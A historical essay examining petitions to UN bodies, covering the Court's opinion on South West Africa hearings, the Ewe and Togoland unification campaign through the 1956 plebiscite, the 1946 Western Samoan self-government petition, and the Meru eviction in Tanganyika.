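Five judges, including the Court's vice-president, Badawi, dissented. They thought the 1950 opinion had preserved the League's system of supervision as it actually operated. They pointed out that the opinion referred to the supervision "which applied" under the League, and that this supervision had not included hearings. They also argued that if the Assembly already had every power the League's Council might have used, it would not have needed the flexibility that the words "as far as possible" gave it. The dissenters declined to consider South Africa's refusal to cooperate, because it came after the opinion they were interpreting. They left open whether the refusal could allow the Assembly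 to depart from that opinion, and said the answer would depend partly on political judgments that were not for the Court to make.

Sir Hersch Lauterpacht agreed with the majority's result but not with all its reasons. He thought that hearings did make supervision stricter. He rejected the suggestion that they would mainly help South Africa by exposing false petitions, because it assumed that "fraudulent petitions are the rule, and not the exception". In his view the committee could hear petitioners only while South Africa withheld its cooperation. He reasoned that a party that had repudiated its own duties could not insist on every limit that the same arrangement placed on the other side.

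Lauterpacht's version is the most convincing. He shared the dissenters' reading of "which applied", and it was the more natural one. But their conclusion would have let South Africa weaken supervision of its conduct by refusing to take part. His approach avoided this without giving the Assembly new powers over a government that cooperated.

The Court's opinion did not bind the Trusteeship Council, whose power to hold hearings came from the Charter. But the opinion's reasoning is still relevant to the UPC petitions that the Council left unexamined after 1957, because the Court accepted that a supervisory body could use other sources of information when a government stopped supplying its own.

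### Hearings after 1961

The Fourth Committee extended its hearings to the Portuguese colonies in 1961. Australia voted for the change because it believed that Portugal's refusal to report on them was a special case and would set no precedent. Two representatives of a liberation movement from Portuguese Guinea and Cape Verde spoke first. In 1963 the Committee agreed on a procedure for hearing petitioners from any non-self-governing territory. When Portugal complained again in 1965, the chairman replied that the majority had already decided the matter.

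The Committee still hears petitioners from these territories. Scartozzi, who studied its 2016 session, counted 17 territories on the UN's list and a record number of petitioners, most of whom spoke about Western Sahara. Each had three minutes, and the chairman interrupted many who ran over. Over parts of three days, they spoke for about five hours in total, longer than the governments' own debate on decolonisation.

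Petitioners in 2016 had to travel to New York at their own expense, which Scartozzi considers a hidden barrier to the right of petition. Many worked for associations based in the United States, while people in the Sahrawi refugee camps could not make the journey. Several petitioners told him that a government had paid for their travel. He proposes letting people speak by video, which would remove travel costs and the main reason for accepting a government's money.

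## The Ewe and Togoland unification petitions, 1947 to 1956

Sylvanus Olympio became the first petitioner to address the Trusteeship Council, in New York in December 1947. He spoke for the Ewe, a West African people whom colonial borders had split between three administrations and who wanted to live under one. Their demand, and a later one to unite the whole of Togoland, stayed prominent at the UN for over a decade, as Heise shows in *Securitising Decolonisation* (2024). The petitioners won hearings, consultative bodies, visiting missions and eventually a plebiscite, but the border between British and French Togoland remained.

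| Date | What petitioners wanted | What they received | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | One administration for all the Ewe, which they would choose by plebiscite | A consultative commission and measures to ease life at the border | Britain and France, with the Council's approval |
| 1950 | Fair elections to an enlarged commission | A recommendation that France investigate its own elections | The General Assembly |
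| January 1952 | An elected body that could deal with unification | A joint council, and a recommendation to widen its powers | Britain and France on the council, the Assembly on the recommendation |
| 1955 and 1956 | Unification with French Togoland, or union with the Gold Coast | A plebiscite in British Togoland only | The UN, then the voters |

### A people under three governments

The Ewe country lies on the Gulf of Guinea between the Volta and Mono rivers. Olympio put its area at about ten thousand square miles, nearly that of Belgium, and its population at one million. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Eleventh Meeting* (1947), he said that Germany and Britain divided the country in 1884 and that Germany took about three-quarters. The British part, often called the Volta Triangle, became the south-eastern corner of the Gold Coast colony.

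The border soon caused trouble for the colonial governments, and in 1894 they set up a customs union for their territories east of the Volta. Germany ended it ten years later to draw trade from the British port of Keta to its own port of Lomé. British and French troops occupied German Togoland in 1914, and in 1920 Britain handed about two-thirds of the territory, including Lomé, to France. The Ewe were now divided among the Gold Coast, British Togoland and French Togoland.

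Their leaders had protested before the partition was final. In September 1919 a group of chiefs and other leaders wrote to the British colonial secretary, Lord Milner, saying they wished to be under British rule. They compared their feelings to those of the people of Alsace and Lorraine when Germany annexed those regions in 1871. In 1928 the chiefs and inhabitants of Wome, in French Togoland, petitioned the League of Nations because the border ran between their villages and their farms. They received only an assurance that they would keep their rights to land on the other side.

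Later that year the governor of the Gold Coast, Sir Ransford Slater, told the League's Permanent Mandates Commission that he could not pretend all the southern tribes were satisfied, but that British policy was "to restrain the tribes from reopening questions" settled in 1919 and 1922.

In the north, the same partition had reunited the Dagomba. The old Anglo-German border had divided them, but the new Anglo-French border left them on the British side, partly in British Togoland and partly in the neighbouring Northern Territories of the Gold Coast. The Dagomba therefore stood to lose from a border change that the Ewe hoped would benefit them.

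The division became harder to bear during the Second World War, when the Vichy government controlled the French side and contact across the border was difficult and sometimes impossible. Ewe organisations on both sides took up the demand for unification and formed the All Ewe Conference, which brought together chiefs, elders and other leaders. In 1946 chiefs and elders signed a convention supporting unification.

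### The petitions of April and August 1947

The UN issued the first petition from the All Ewe Conference (1947) on 10 April 1947, as a two-page document. By December the Council had nine petitions before it about the two Togolands. Britain's colonial secretary, Arthur Creech Jones, told Parliament that the petitioners' main claim was for a single administration for the Ewe people (Hansard, 1948).

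The All Ewe Conference set out its case more fully on 9 August 1947 in a 24-page petition. It asked for a plebiscite in which the Ewe would choose their administering authority, and for a chance to support the petition in person. The plebiscite was a tactful proposal because the Conference did not have to tell either government that the Ewe preferred the other. The signatories of an older petition, included in the appendix, had stated their preference openly. They wanted the whole country to be under Britain, but would accept looser trade restrictions if international arrangements prevented this.

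The Council handled the petitions generously. One from French Togoland missed the two-month deadline, but France agreed to discuss it anyway. Its representative, Laurentie, said in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Fourth Meeting* (1947) that it would be "absolutely ridiculous" to leave out one petition when the Council was examining the others from the same area. On 20 November the Council agreed to hear the petitioners if they could reach New York by about 8 December, less than three weeks away. Olympio, a businessman from French Togoland, told the Council that none of the chiefs had been able to come in time.

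*Civil Rights Organizations, the Black Press, and Ethnic Nationalist Movements in Africa*, an article by Marius Kothor for the African American Intellectual History Society, describes a 1947 petition to the Council with 800,000 signatures, which is far more than it could have had. Olympio estimated that there were only about a million Ewe, including children. The UN's 24-page version of the August petition would have needed more than 33,000 names on every page. The UN may have left signature sheets out of the version it circulated, so the hearing is better evidence. When Iraq's representative, Khalidy, asked how far the petition reflected public opinion, Olympio pointed to the convention that the chiefs and elders had signed. He would very likely have mentioned 800,000 signatures if the petition had them. The figure was more probably the number of people for whom the petitioners claimed to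 speak.

### The reply from Britain and France

The two governments answered in November 1947 with a joint memorandum. They rejected unification but accepted that the border caused difficulties for the Ewe and other peoples. They promised economic, fiscal, educational and administrative measures to reduce and eventually remove these difficulties.

To coordinate this work, Britain and France offered a Standing Consultative Commission for Togoland Affairs. The governor of the Gold Coast and the French commissioner in Togoland would chair it jointly, with two African members from each territory. The four Africans would outnumber the two officials, but the commission could only advise the administrations that those officials ran.

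Olympio called the proposals "hopelessly inadequate". The governments had set no date for removing the customs barrier, and had not explained how they would choose the African members or what powers the commission would have. They alone would appoint its permanent secretariat. He did agree with the governments that a separate Ewe state would be too small to govern itself efficiently, but he thought this was a reason to join the three parts, not to keep them apart.

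The governments also questioned how united the petitioners were. According to Olympio, the governments argued that the Ewe of French Togoland wanted only to restore the old German Togoland under one administration, while those on the British side wanted a self-governing Ewe country. He denied that this disagreement existed. Within five years, however, whether to unify the Ewe or Togoland had become the campaign's central difficulty.

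### Olympio before the Council

On 8 December, Olympio spoke at the Council table for more than an hour and a half. He began in French, to explain to the French delegation that he would speak English because he also represented the Ewe under British administration and because English was convenient for the Council. He could answer members' questions but not ask them any.

Olympio's best evidence was about daily life. A man in Lomé could not change his francs into sterling to send to his wife and children in Keta. He could not send them goods, even local salt or maize. People needed a passport to cross from one territory to the other. Olympio said that for many of them these restrictions were not merely a disadvantage but "a misery".

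Australia's representative, Forsyth, pressed Olympio for other practical harms. Olympio readily agreed that having two administrations did not harm health services if both were well developed, but he said it did harm education. France wanted its colonial subjects to share the French outlook and Britain did not, so children from the two school systems grew up almost unable to work together. When the American representative, Gerig, asked whether a customs union would solve most of the economic problems, Olympio said it would improve the position considerably. His candour made him a credible witness, but his answers also suggested that the governments could meet much of the complaint without moving the border.

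Olympio had also complained that the Ewe country had no permanent road, no secondary school and no hospital worthy of the name. Khalidy asked whether these shortcomings were a separate grievance. Olympio replied that he had mentioned them only because the governments claimed to have made substantial progress. He said the Ewe wanted unification and were not yet asking for self-government, though he expected them to be ready for it in a few years.

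China's representative, Liu Chieh, then asked which administration the Ewe would prefer. The Council's president, Sayre, recalled the English legal rule that nobody has to incriminate himself, and said Olympio did not have to answer. Garreau of France assured Olympio that he could speak frankly. Olympio referred them both to the request for a plebiscite. But he had already told Liu Chieh that the Ewe preferred British education insofar as it made some effort to respect their institutions.

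### The Gold Coast and the north

The petitioners never overcame two objections raised at the hearing. One concerned the Ewe who lived in the Gold Coast, who numbered about 170,000. Berendsen of New Zealand agreed that it was extremely anomalous for one people to live under three administrations, but pointed out that the Council had authority only over trust territories. Britain had told the Ewe much the same.

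Olympio answered that the land had belonged to the Ewe before it was a colony. He reminded the Council that under the UN Charter the interests of the inhabitants were paramount in colonies as well. Berendsen was right about the Council's powers, but Britain had partly created the legal obstacle, because it could have placed the Ewe part of the Gold Coast under trusteeship.

The other objection was about the peoples of northern Togoland, who were not Ewe. Olympio did not want to cut them off, and told Gerig that he would like all of Togoland and the Ewe part of the Gold Coast under one administration. Sir Alan Burns of Britain asked whether this would separate the Dagomba of Togoland from the larger group in the Gold Coast. Olympio suggested bringing them all into Togoland. Burns asked whether he was qualified to speak for the Dagomba. Olympio said he was not, but thought they would probably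 agree.

Berendsen warned that the northern peoples might not want "to be engulfed" in a plebiscite of the whole country, and said the Council would have to hear from them before forming an opinion. Olympio estimated that they numbered about 600,000 in the two Togolands, which on his own figures for the Ewe made them a minority of more than two-fifths. Their share may well have been larger, because his figure of 200,000 to 300,000 Ewe in British Togoland looks too high. Another petitioner put that territory's entire population at 383,563 in 1952, and Olympio himself counted 92,000 Dagomba there.

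### What the Council decided in 1947

The Council responded with a unanimous resolution that the two sides later described differently. Creech Jones told Parliament that the Council had welcomed the measures the two governments proposed and invited them to go further in the same spirit. Olympio recalled in the UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 300th Meeting* (1952) that the Council had found that most of the Ewe wanted unification, and had called for more definite arrangements and a solution to the problem.

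Both descriptions could be accurate, since a resolution can acknowledge a demand without deciding the response. The Council left Britain and France to decide how much to change, and did not order a plebiscite or ask them to unite the territories.

The hearing brought the Ewe publicity. During the same visit, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, gave a dinner for Olympio in Harlem. According to AAIHS, he told the guests that the immediate aim was to remove the red tape that kept the Ewe from moving freely, and that American organisations could help by publicising the case. *Ebony* magazine and the *New York Amsterdam News* covered the movement extensively in the following years.

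### The elections to the consultative commission

Britain hoped that the commission would meet for the first time in May 1948. On 14 June the All Ewe Conference (1948) sent the UN another eight-page petition. A visiting mission went to Togoland in 1949, concluded that the demand for unification had become "a nationalistic movement", and recommended a solution in the interest of peace and stability in the region.

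The governments responded by enlarging the commission and asking it to find out the "real wishes and interests" of the people. The Council endorsed the plan in 1950 and hoped that the commission would represent the different groups fairly. The commission's report on whether people wanted unification could be no more reliable than the elections that chose its members, and the governments that controlled those elections had already rejected unification.

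The president of the Comité de l'Unité togolaise, Olympio's party in French Togoland, complained in a petition to the UN about how France had arranged the elections there. He alleged that the authorities had arrested and imprisoned people who wanted local custom followed. He or his party added to the petition five times. Other petitioners wrote to the UN to contradict him, and France defended itself in the Fourth Committee in October 1950.

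On 2 December 1950 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 441 (V), *The Ewe problem*. The Assembly stressed the need for democratic elections and recommended that France promptly investigate the complaints and report to the Trusteeship Council at its next session. It also asked the Council to include a special section on the Ewe question in its next annual report.

The Assembly gave the petitioners more than the Council had. It treated their complaint as serious and set a date for a reply. But it left France to investigate its own conduct, and it neither suspended the elections nor proposed an outside inquiry. France was the obvious body to establish the facts because it had the officials and the records, but it was a poor choice to judge whether its own officials had imprisoned opponents to influence a vote.

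### The joint council

In 1951 the two governments proposed a joint council for the two Togolands, and the Trusteeship Council took up the question that summer. The US State Department's *The Ewe question in the Trusteeship Council* lists a separate meeting of the Council's administering members in New York on 3 July. Such consultation is normal among governments with a common interest, but these members held half the Council's votes, and the petitioners could not attend.

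The petitioners took their objections to the Assembly. They argued that a joint council could not solve the problem and that its members would not fairly represent everyone. In resolution 555 (VI) of 18 January 1952, the UN General Assembly's *The Ewe and Togoland unification problem* (1952), the Assembly accepted much of what they wanted. It recommended that Britain and France:

- consult the parties and groups about election procedures before setting up the joint council;
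- allow the council to consider every aspect of unification and make recommendations on it.

The Assembly also recommended that the Trusteeship Council either send a special mission to Togoland or have the next regular mission study the problem thoroughly and propose solutions. The Council chose the regular mission.

Another petitioner, Odame, sat on the joint council and described it to the Fourth Committee in December 1952. He said that the governments had ignored the requests of the people of Togoland for elections by universal adult suffrage and an equal number of seats for each territory, and that France controlled the members from its side. He also said that the governments had written the agenda and limited it so tightly that the council was useless. He believed they wanted the council to fail so that the people of Togoland would look unfit for independence.

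Odame could not prove that motive, and a council can fail for less sinister reasons. But a government that sets an advisory body's agenda can keep the main question off it. The Assembly had seen this risk in January when it asked for wider powers for the council, though it could only recommend them.

### From Ewe unification to Togoland unification

By the end of 1952 the main demand was to unify the two Togolands. China's representative in the Fourth Committee, S. S. Liu, asked Olympio why the emphasis had changed. Olympio replied that his organisation had "merely bowed to the facts". Britain would not allow the UN to discuss the Ewe of the Gold Coast, and the visiting missions of 1949 and 1952 had said that the matter was outside their competence. Uniting the two Togolands would bring together at least three-quarters of the Ewe, as a step towards uniting them all.

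The limits on the UN's authority had pushed the petitioners from Ewe unification towards the unification of Togoland. This was a reasonable adjustment, but it meant they needed the support of more people. Almost everyone accepted that most Ewe wanted to live under one administration. To unite Togoland, the movement also had to win over hundreds of thousands of northerners, and Olympio had admitted in 1947 that he could not speak for them. Opinion on this new demand was divided among the people concerned.

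The Joint Togoland Congress, a group of organisations in British Togoland, wanted a united Togoland because it feared that Britain was absorbing the territory into the Gold Coast. Its representative, Antor, told the Fourth Committee that Britain ran the southern section as part of the Gold Coast colony and the northern section as part of the Northern Territories. Under the Gold Coast's new constitution, Togoland had a small minority of seats in the legislature and none in the Executive Council. He said the border with the Gold Coast had virtually disappeared, while the one with French Togoland remained.

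The delays helped Britain, because the administration of British Togoland became harder to separate from that of the Gold Coast while the UN waited for each new commission, council or mission.

The rise of the Gold Coast also discouraged some of the movement's earlier supporters. According to a 1951 document in the files of the US State Department, they hesitated because they feared annexation by the Gold Coast. Leaders in Accra, its capital, had more power, prestige and organisational skill than the All Ewe Conference. They would be unlikely to tolerate a rival government across the border based on a tribal principle, since it would threaten their own country's unity.

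Late in 1952 the unification parties issued a joint declaration asking Britain and France to hand over their powers to a UN high commissioner, who would govern a united Togoland for five years and then make it independent. They no longer asked for a choice between Britain and France. According to Odame, all three main parties in British Togoland supported the plan.

### Rival petitioners

Some petitioners from Togoland did not want unification. Gerig had already mentioned "dissenting opinions" in 1947. In French Togoland the main opponents were the Parti togolais du progrès and the Union des Chefs et des populations du nord, a party of northern chiefs. The northern party broke away from Olympio's party in 1951, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *French Togoland (1946-1960)*, a chronology of the territory.

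Both parties sent representatives to the Assembly for its debate of 1951 and 1952. In its resolution, the Assembly recorded the complaints of Olympio's side and noted that the other two had made statements "in a different sense". It did not say which side had more support. France and Britain could now cite petitioners as well as their own officials when they argued that opinion was divided.

Antor told the Fourth Committee that France controlled the Parti togolais du progrès, and Odame said that its members were acting under pressure. The petition procedure had no way to test these claims. The Council's rules did not require petitioners to say who had paid for their journey or written their speech. A government could therefore encourage friendly petitioners without breaking any rule, but a party might also have sincerely agreed with the government.

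The unification parties gave northerners some reason for doubt. Olympio complained that "illiterate nominees of the Administration" from the north outnumbered his party, and contrasted them with the people of the "more advanced" south. He may have been right that France had manipulated the elections, but northerners who heard him could reasonably have wondered how they would fare in a state that his party led.

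### The mission of 1952

The visiting mission reached Lomé on 21 August 1952. Olympio told the Fourth Committee that French officials had tried to stop the mission from seeing how strong the unification movement was. He said they banned public demonstrations, refused his party the use of the football ground and told government and commercial employees to leave the movement or lose their jobs. Police and soldiers broke up the crowds that welcomed the mission, and some people suffered broken arms or ribs. The party moved its rally to a coconut plantation owned by its president. The governor then closed the border to keep out supporters from British Togoland, and the mission did not attend the rally.

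The petitioners also criticised the mission. Antor said it spent only ten days in British Togoland, under close guard, and had no opportunity to discuss the joint council with the political parties. Olympio complained that its report listed the petitioners' statements as "allegations" and reproduced the local authorities' comments beside them. This reminded him of the Standing Committee on Petitions, which in his view treated whatever an African said as an allegation and the government's denial as the truth.

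Olympio was a party leader describing his opponents, so his account of the violence should be read with some caution. The mission's method was no better suited to establishing what had happened. It compiled a list of accusations and denials, which the Secretariat could have done in New York, even though the mission had been in Lomé on the day and could have questioned witnesses before they dispersed.

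The mission collected more useful evidence on public opinion. It received 2,899 communications about unification at one place alone, 325 of them within a few minutes. Antor said that the mission's figures showed an overwhelming majority for unification under the UN, while France told the Council that the number of communications was of no importance. Antor went too far because the letters were part of a campaign and not a random sample of opinion. Olympio explained that the All Ewe Conference had asked its sections to write in support of the joint declaration. But France also went too far, because a campaign that could produce thousands of letters under the conditions Olympio described must have had considerable support.

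Antor's membership figures had the same problem. He claimed that the Congress had 176,593 members in British Togoland, or 46 per cent of the population, including children. Some people probably belonged to several of its organisations, which included a youth movement, a farmers' union and a union of drivers and former soldiers. Antor offered to let any visiting mission inspect the register. He also told the committee that Britain had kept the Congress's northern secretary from getting the passport, inoculations and dollars he needed to travel to New York. The secretary's absence meant that the committee could not question the one member of the delegation who might have shown that northerners supported unification.

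The Trusteeship Council responded to the mission's report with a resolution. Olympio thought the Council had designed it to dispose of the problem without offending anybody. He asked the Fourth Committee whether his people would have to riot before the UN acted, but added that they rejected freedom won by force.

The petitions continued, and on 14 July 1953 the UN Trusteeship Council answered three from British Togoland with one resolution, *Petitions relating to the Ewe and Togoland unification problem* (1953). The UN General Assembly's *General Assembly, 8th session, official records, 4th Committee, 391st meeting* (1953) shows that the question was still a separate item on the Assembly's agenda that December.

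### Two hundred thousand communications

In 1955 the Assembly and the Council asked another visiting mission to study the unification problem and the future of British Togoland. The mission received more than 200,000 communications in the two territories. According to the United Nations study, most were slogans or short statements supporting one political outcome or another.

The mission sent fewer than 100 of the communications it received, or fewer than one in 2,000, to the Secretary-General to circulate as petitions. It treated the rest as intended for its own information, as the Council's rules allowed.

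The mission had good reasons for this. It spent 35 days in the two territories and would have had to read more than 5,700 communications a day. A slogan in favour of unification contained no facts for a government to answer, and the mission could take the slogans into account in its report. The Council discussed that report at a special session in November 1955.

Still, the mission's sorting had a weakness, because a complaint on the same sheet as a slogan could easily have gone no further than the mission. The mission sorted the Togoland communications itself, whereas the Council later appointed two of its members, Australia and India, to study those from the French Cameroons.

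The petition procedure was also no longer adequate for the campaign, because letters could show that many people cared about Togoland's future but not how many held each view. A vote could measure that, and the All Ewe Conference had asked for one in 1947.

### The plebiscite of May 1956

The Conference had asked for a vote in which the whole of Eweland would choose a single administering authority. Instead, at the UN's request, Britain held a plebiscite in British Togoland alone on 9 May 1956, under UN supervision. Voters chose between union with the Gold Coast, which was about to become independent, and separation from it. Voters in French Togoland took no part. Graphic Online's *The brouhaha over Togoland Plebiscite. The historical fact* points out that the Ewe of the Gold Coast, including the people of Peki, Tongu and Anlo, took no part either.

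The figures below come from Graphic Online's *UN Trusteeship system and Western Togoland*.

| Choice | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Union with the Gold Coast | 93,093 | 58% |
| Separation from the Gold Coast | 67,492 | 42% |

Turnout was 83 per cent, which implies an electorate of about 193,000. Antor had claimed 176,593 members, equal to nine-tenths of that electorate, but well under half that number voted for separation. Opinion may have changed in four years, and a vote for separation left open the possibility of joining French Togoland without being a vote to do so. Even so, the result suggests that the membership figures had greatly overstated support for unification.

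The territory voted in six districts. Non-Ewe voters in the north overwhelmingly chose union, while the Ewe districts of Kpandu and Ho favoured separation. The northern vote outweighed the Ewe one, although Berendsen had worried in 1947 that a general plebiscite would engulf the northern peoples.

The Assembly was still hearing petitioners about the future of French Togoland when it took up the UN plebiscite commissioner's report, according to the United Nations' *Requests for hearings*. British Togoland joined the Gold Coast at independence in March 1957, against the wishes of most voters in Kpandu and Ho. This put two of the three parts of the Ewe country in one state, Ghana, but left out the Ewe of French Togoland.

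## Petitions from Western Samoa, Meru and the Marshall Islands

The Ewe had to persuade two governments to change a border, while the petitioners from Western Samoa, Meru and the Marshall Islands each had to persuade only one government. The leaders of Western Samoa asked for self-government, and New Zealand gave them much of what they wanted within about a year. The Meru of Tanganyika asked for the return of some land, but Britain kept them off it, although most of the governments that voted in the General Assembly wanted it returned. The people of the Marshall Islands asked for an end to nuclear tests, but the United States continued testing with the Trusteeship Council's approval.

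### The Samoan petition of November 1946

New Zealand took Western Samoa from Germany in 1914 and later governed it under a League of Nations mandate. In 1946 it drafted a trusteeship agreement to replace the mandate. According to the United Nations (1947) report on Western Samoa, New Zealand presented the draft to the UN on 28 October and showed it to Samoan leaders two days later. One of the Fautua, the three high chiefs who advised the administration, objected that Samoans should have seen it earlier. A member of the Legislative Council thought Samoa's future was again being decided without its people's consent, as it had been when foreign powers divided Samoa in 1899 and handed it to New Zealand in 1919.

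At the leaders' request, New Zealand's Administrator called a fono, or council, of all Samoa. It opened on 13 November, and he distributed 180 copies of the draft agreement in Samoan. Officials had to invent new words for the ideas of trusteeship. The delegates then talked for four days with no New Zealanders present, and on 18 November they gave the Administrator a petition. He and an envoy of Prime Minister Peter Fraser of New Zealand spent three days trying to persuade them that the agreement was consistent with their petition, but the Samoans did not change their minds.

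The United Nations' *Petition from Leaders and Representatives of Western Samoa* (1947) contains three requests:

- self-government for Samoa;
- New Zealand to act as protector and adviser, as Britain did for Tonga;
- a meeting between Western Samoa and American-ruled Eastern Samoa about the "unnatural division" of the islands.

The three Fautua signed the Western Samoan petition, along with the four Samoan members of the Legislative Council, an associate judge and 98 district representatives. They asked the Administrator in writing to forward it to the UN, so it went through the government, a route that some Council members later distrusted.

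The Parliament of Samoa describes the demand as one for immediate independence with New Zealand as protector. The petitioners themselves asked for "self-government", which they called their "ultimate aim" in one passage. The UN mission that later visited Samoa inferred from this phrase that the demand for immediate self-government arose only after the petition. But New Zealand's representative, Berendsen, told a UN sub-committee five days after the petition that the Samoans thought they were ready now. His is the more natural reading, since the petitioners attached no delay to their request.

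The General Assembly nevertheless approved the trusteeship agreement on 13 December 1946. The Trusteeship Council did not yet exist, so nobody had examined the petition.

### A government that asked for an inquiry

New Zealand openly acknowledged the Samoans' opposition. Berendsen told the sub-committee that they did "not want an Agreement at all", and that this should surprise nobody, since they were a proud and intelligent people. He predicted that one of the UN Trusteeship Council's first questions would be whether Samoa was ready for self-government. New Zealand forwarded the petition on 24 January 1947, and in March Berendsen told the Council that his government regarded it "with the utmost sympathy".

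On 22 April Berendsen asked the Council to investigate in Western Samoa, and the members agreed unanimously. Two days later they authorised a mission to look into the petition and to stay long enough "to ascertain all the relevant facts". The Council could not have sent a mission without New Zealand's agreement on the timing, which another government could have withheld.

The Council chose its president, Sayre, for the mission, along with Ryckmans of Belgium and Khalidy of Iraq. Eduardo Cruz-Coke, a Chilean senator, replaced Khalidy, who could not go. Felix Keesing, an anthropologist, joined as a consultant. The mission was in the region from 4 July to 28 August, apart from a short visit to Tonga to see the system that the petitioners had mentioned. It had about eight weeks for a population of about 71,000, whereas the 1952 mission spent ten days in British Togoland, which had more than five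 times as many people.

### What the Samoans wanted, and how many wanted it

The mission asked the petitioners to explain what they meant, which the later written procedure rarely allowed. The Samoan leaders answered in July with a five-point plan. The three Fautua would be joint heads of state. The 41 Faipule, or district representatives, would form a parliament with three or four Europeans. New Zealand's representative would have a limited veto, which Samoans could appeal to the UN. Advisory committees would cover subjects such as health and education, and a Samoan commission would help to fill government posts on merit. New Zealand would also return the lands of the Reparation Estates, the plantations it had taken from German owners.

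Public support looked almost unanimous. Only the leaders of Falealili, a district of 2,600 people, told the mission that self-government should follow a period of education, even though the district's three representatives had signed the petition in November. The mission attributed this discrepancy to Samoan custom, under which people who disagree with a collective decision do not say so when their leaders present it, but may oppose it later.

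In private, some Samoans and many Europeans said that a large proportion of the population, perhaps a majority, did not want immediate self-government. Several of these Samoans had ties to the administration, and the mission recognised that this limited the value of their evidence. A committee of European residents wanted a transition of about ten years. The mission's members disagreed about how many Samoans shared these doubts, but agreed that the opposition was politically negligible and concerned only the timing.

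These findings were much better evidence of opinion than the petition alone. The signatures of 106 leaders could not show what ordinary people thought, and a reader in New York would have had no reason to suspect that Falealili had reservations.

### The new government of Western Samoa

The mission concluded that Samoans could not yet run a modern government without outside help. Very few had any secondary education, and New Zealand had given them only minor posts in the administration. But the mission did not see this as a reason to wait, because people learn to govern through practice. It thought the risks of trouble were greater "if much is withheld than if much is given".

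It recommended a Government of Western Samoa headed by a Council of State, in which the three Fautua would sit with a New Zealand High Commissioner. New Zealand would keep control of the constitution, foreign relations, defence and currency. The High Commissioner would preside, have the sole right to propose financial bills, and be able to disallow any law. The Samoans would gain a share of executive power, but not the final say on most questions that their own plan had given them.

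The mission advised against the demand to break up the Reparation Estates, relying on New Zealand's promise to spend the profits on Samoa. It said it had no authority to consider the demand for reunion with Eastern Samoa, a United States possession outside the trusteeship system.

Delay could have undermined even the limited offer. The mission expected the Council to discuss its report in November 1947 and the General Assembly to do so in September 1948. Meanwhile, the Samoans were unlikely to accept any proposal from New Zealand, for fear of losing a better one from the UN. The mission therefore told both sides informally how its thinking was developing. On 27 August, just before the mission left, New Zealand's acting prime minister, Walter Nash, announced plans that closely matched its recommendations.

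New Zealand set up the Council of State under a 1947 amendment act. The petitioners did not achieve their larger aim until 1962, when Western Samoa became independent.

The petition most likely affected the speed and extent of the 1947 reforms more than the decision to make them. New Zealand had been considering reforms before the mission arrived, and it had already accepted self-government as the goal of trusteeship. But the mission found that Samoans would not have been satisfied with piecemeal improvements, and it gave New Zealand an outside opinion in favour of moving quickly.

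### The eviction of the Meru

The Meru lived on the slopes of Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika, above a ring of land that the Germans had given to European settlers. To relieve their land shortage, the Meru bought two former German farms at Ngare Nanyuki in 1929 and 1930. *Meru* (1953), a letter by an observer who lived in the area, describes how Britain came to remove them.

In 1947 a judge, Mark Wilson, proposed a redistribution of land around Mount Meru and Kilimanjaro, and the colonial government adopted his plan with changes. The 130,000 acres between the two mountains would become a single European block for ranching and dairying. The government said this would make cattle disease easier to control. The Meru would have to leave two farms that covered 5,800 acres. In return they would receive about 11,000 acres of European-held land and another 18,000 acres at Kingori, where the government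 laid a water pipeline.

The plan rested on the assumption that Africans could not ranch to European standards. The letter's author generally sided with the government but doubted this, because Meru farmers nearby grew coffee as well as their European neighbours did. He added that the local British officials had opposed the plan, and that people in the district attributed it to a group of settlers.

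The Meru chief agreed reluctantly, but most of his people did not. In August 1951 the Meru Citizens' Union asked the Trusteeship Council to stop the eviction. The government then passed a special law that allowed it to remove the inhabitants by force. Between 17 November and 12 December officials cleared the farms, destroyed nearly 500 huts and impounded the livestock.

Fenner Brockway, a Labour member of the British Parliament, pointed out in July 1952 that the Council had not yet considered the petition (Hansard, 1952). He said that a UN mission had seen advantages in the land transfer but had advised against eviction because Africans opposed it.

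### Britain's reply and the Council's resolution

Britain sent the Council its observations on 22 December 1951, ten days after the eviction ended. The observations, reproduced in the United Nations' *Petition from Representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe Concerning Tanganyika* (1952), still refer to the families as "at present living" at Ngare Nanyuki and describe in the future tense the help they would receive. Britain's main document did not tell the Council that British officials had destroyed the families' homes, probably because it was drafted before the eviction.

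Britain argued that the Council should judge the scheme as a whole. The tribe would gain far more land than it lost and pay nothing for it, and Britain would refund the price of the two farms. Europeans had already given up land under the same plan. Britain said it could not now let some of the Meru refuse "their part of the bargain", though the families on the two farms had never agreed to one. Britain suggested that the Council take no action.

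The Meru sent Kirilo Japhet, the union's secretary, to New York with a lawyer, Earle Seaton. The Council heard them and on 22 July 1952 adopted a resolution by 8 votes to 1. The Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and El Salvador abstained.

Hansard (1952) prints the text in its record of 30 July. The Council regretted that Britain had moved any of the Meru and that it had used force. It urged generous compensation and help with new huts. It also stated the principle that future schemes should not move a settled African community without "a clear expression of their collective consent".

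This was one of the stronger resolutions the Council adopted on a specific complaint, but it gave the Meru no land. The Council applied its principle only to future schemes and accepted that this scheme benefited most Africans in the area. It recommended that Britain "intensify its educational campaign" to convince the Meru of the value of moving. Tanganyika's governor replied that nothing in the resolution conflicted with what his government was already doing.

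### Japhet before the Fourth Committee

Japhet took the case to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee that autumn. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952) records members' questions on 1 December. Scott of New Zealand asked how Kingori could have such different soil and rainfall when it was only nine to twenty miles away. Japhet explained that the mountain sloped steeply, and that Ngare Nanyuki was high up, near the forest, and had a river. Kingori was lower and had little rain, as well as mosquitoes and tsetse flies. He said the government's pipeline had not made Kingori as good as the land the Meru had lost.

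He also described how the government had prepared Kingori. When the Meru refused to provide labour, the district commissioner arrested their leaders, and about 5,000 people went to his office to protest. They agreed to send young men to do the work if he released the leaders. This account came from one side, but it would help explain why so few people later accepted the new land.

The parties disagreed about basic facts:

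| Question | Meru petitioners | British side |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did the eviction affect? | About 3,000 | About 1,500 |
| How much land did the Meru lose? | About 78,000 acres | 5,800 acres |
| Was Kingori as good as the old land? | No | Better |

The two sides disagreed over land partly because they were counting different things. Japhet told the committee that the Meru had lost all of what they called the Northern Meru Reserve, and that the two farms were only a small part of it. The letter from Tanganyika dismisses the larger figure as false. That is too simple, because the Meru could have lost the use of the land even though they did not own all of it under British law.

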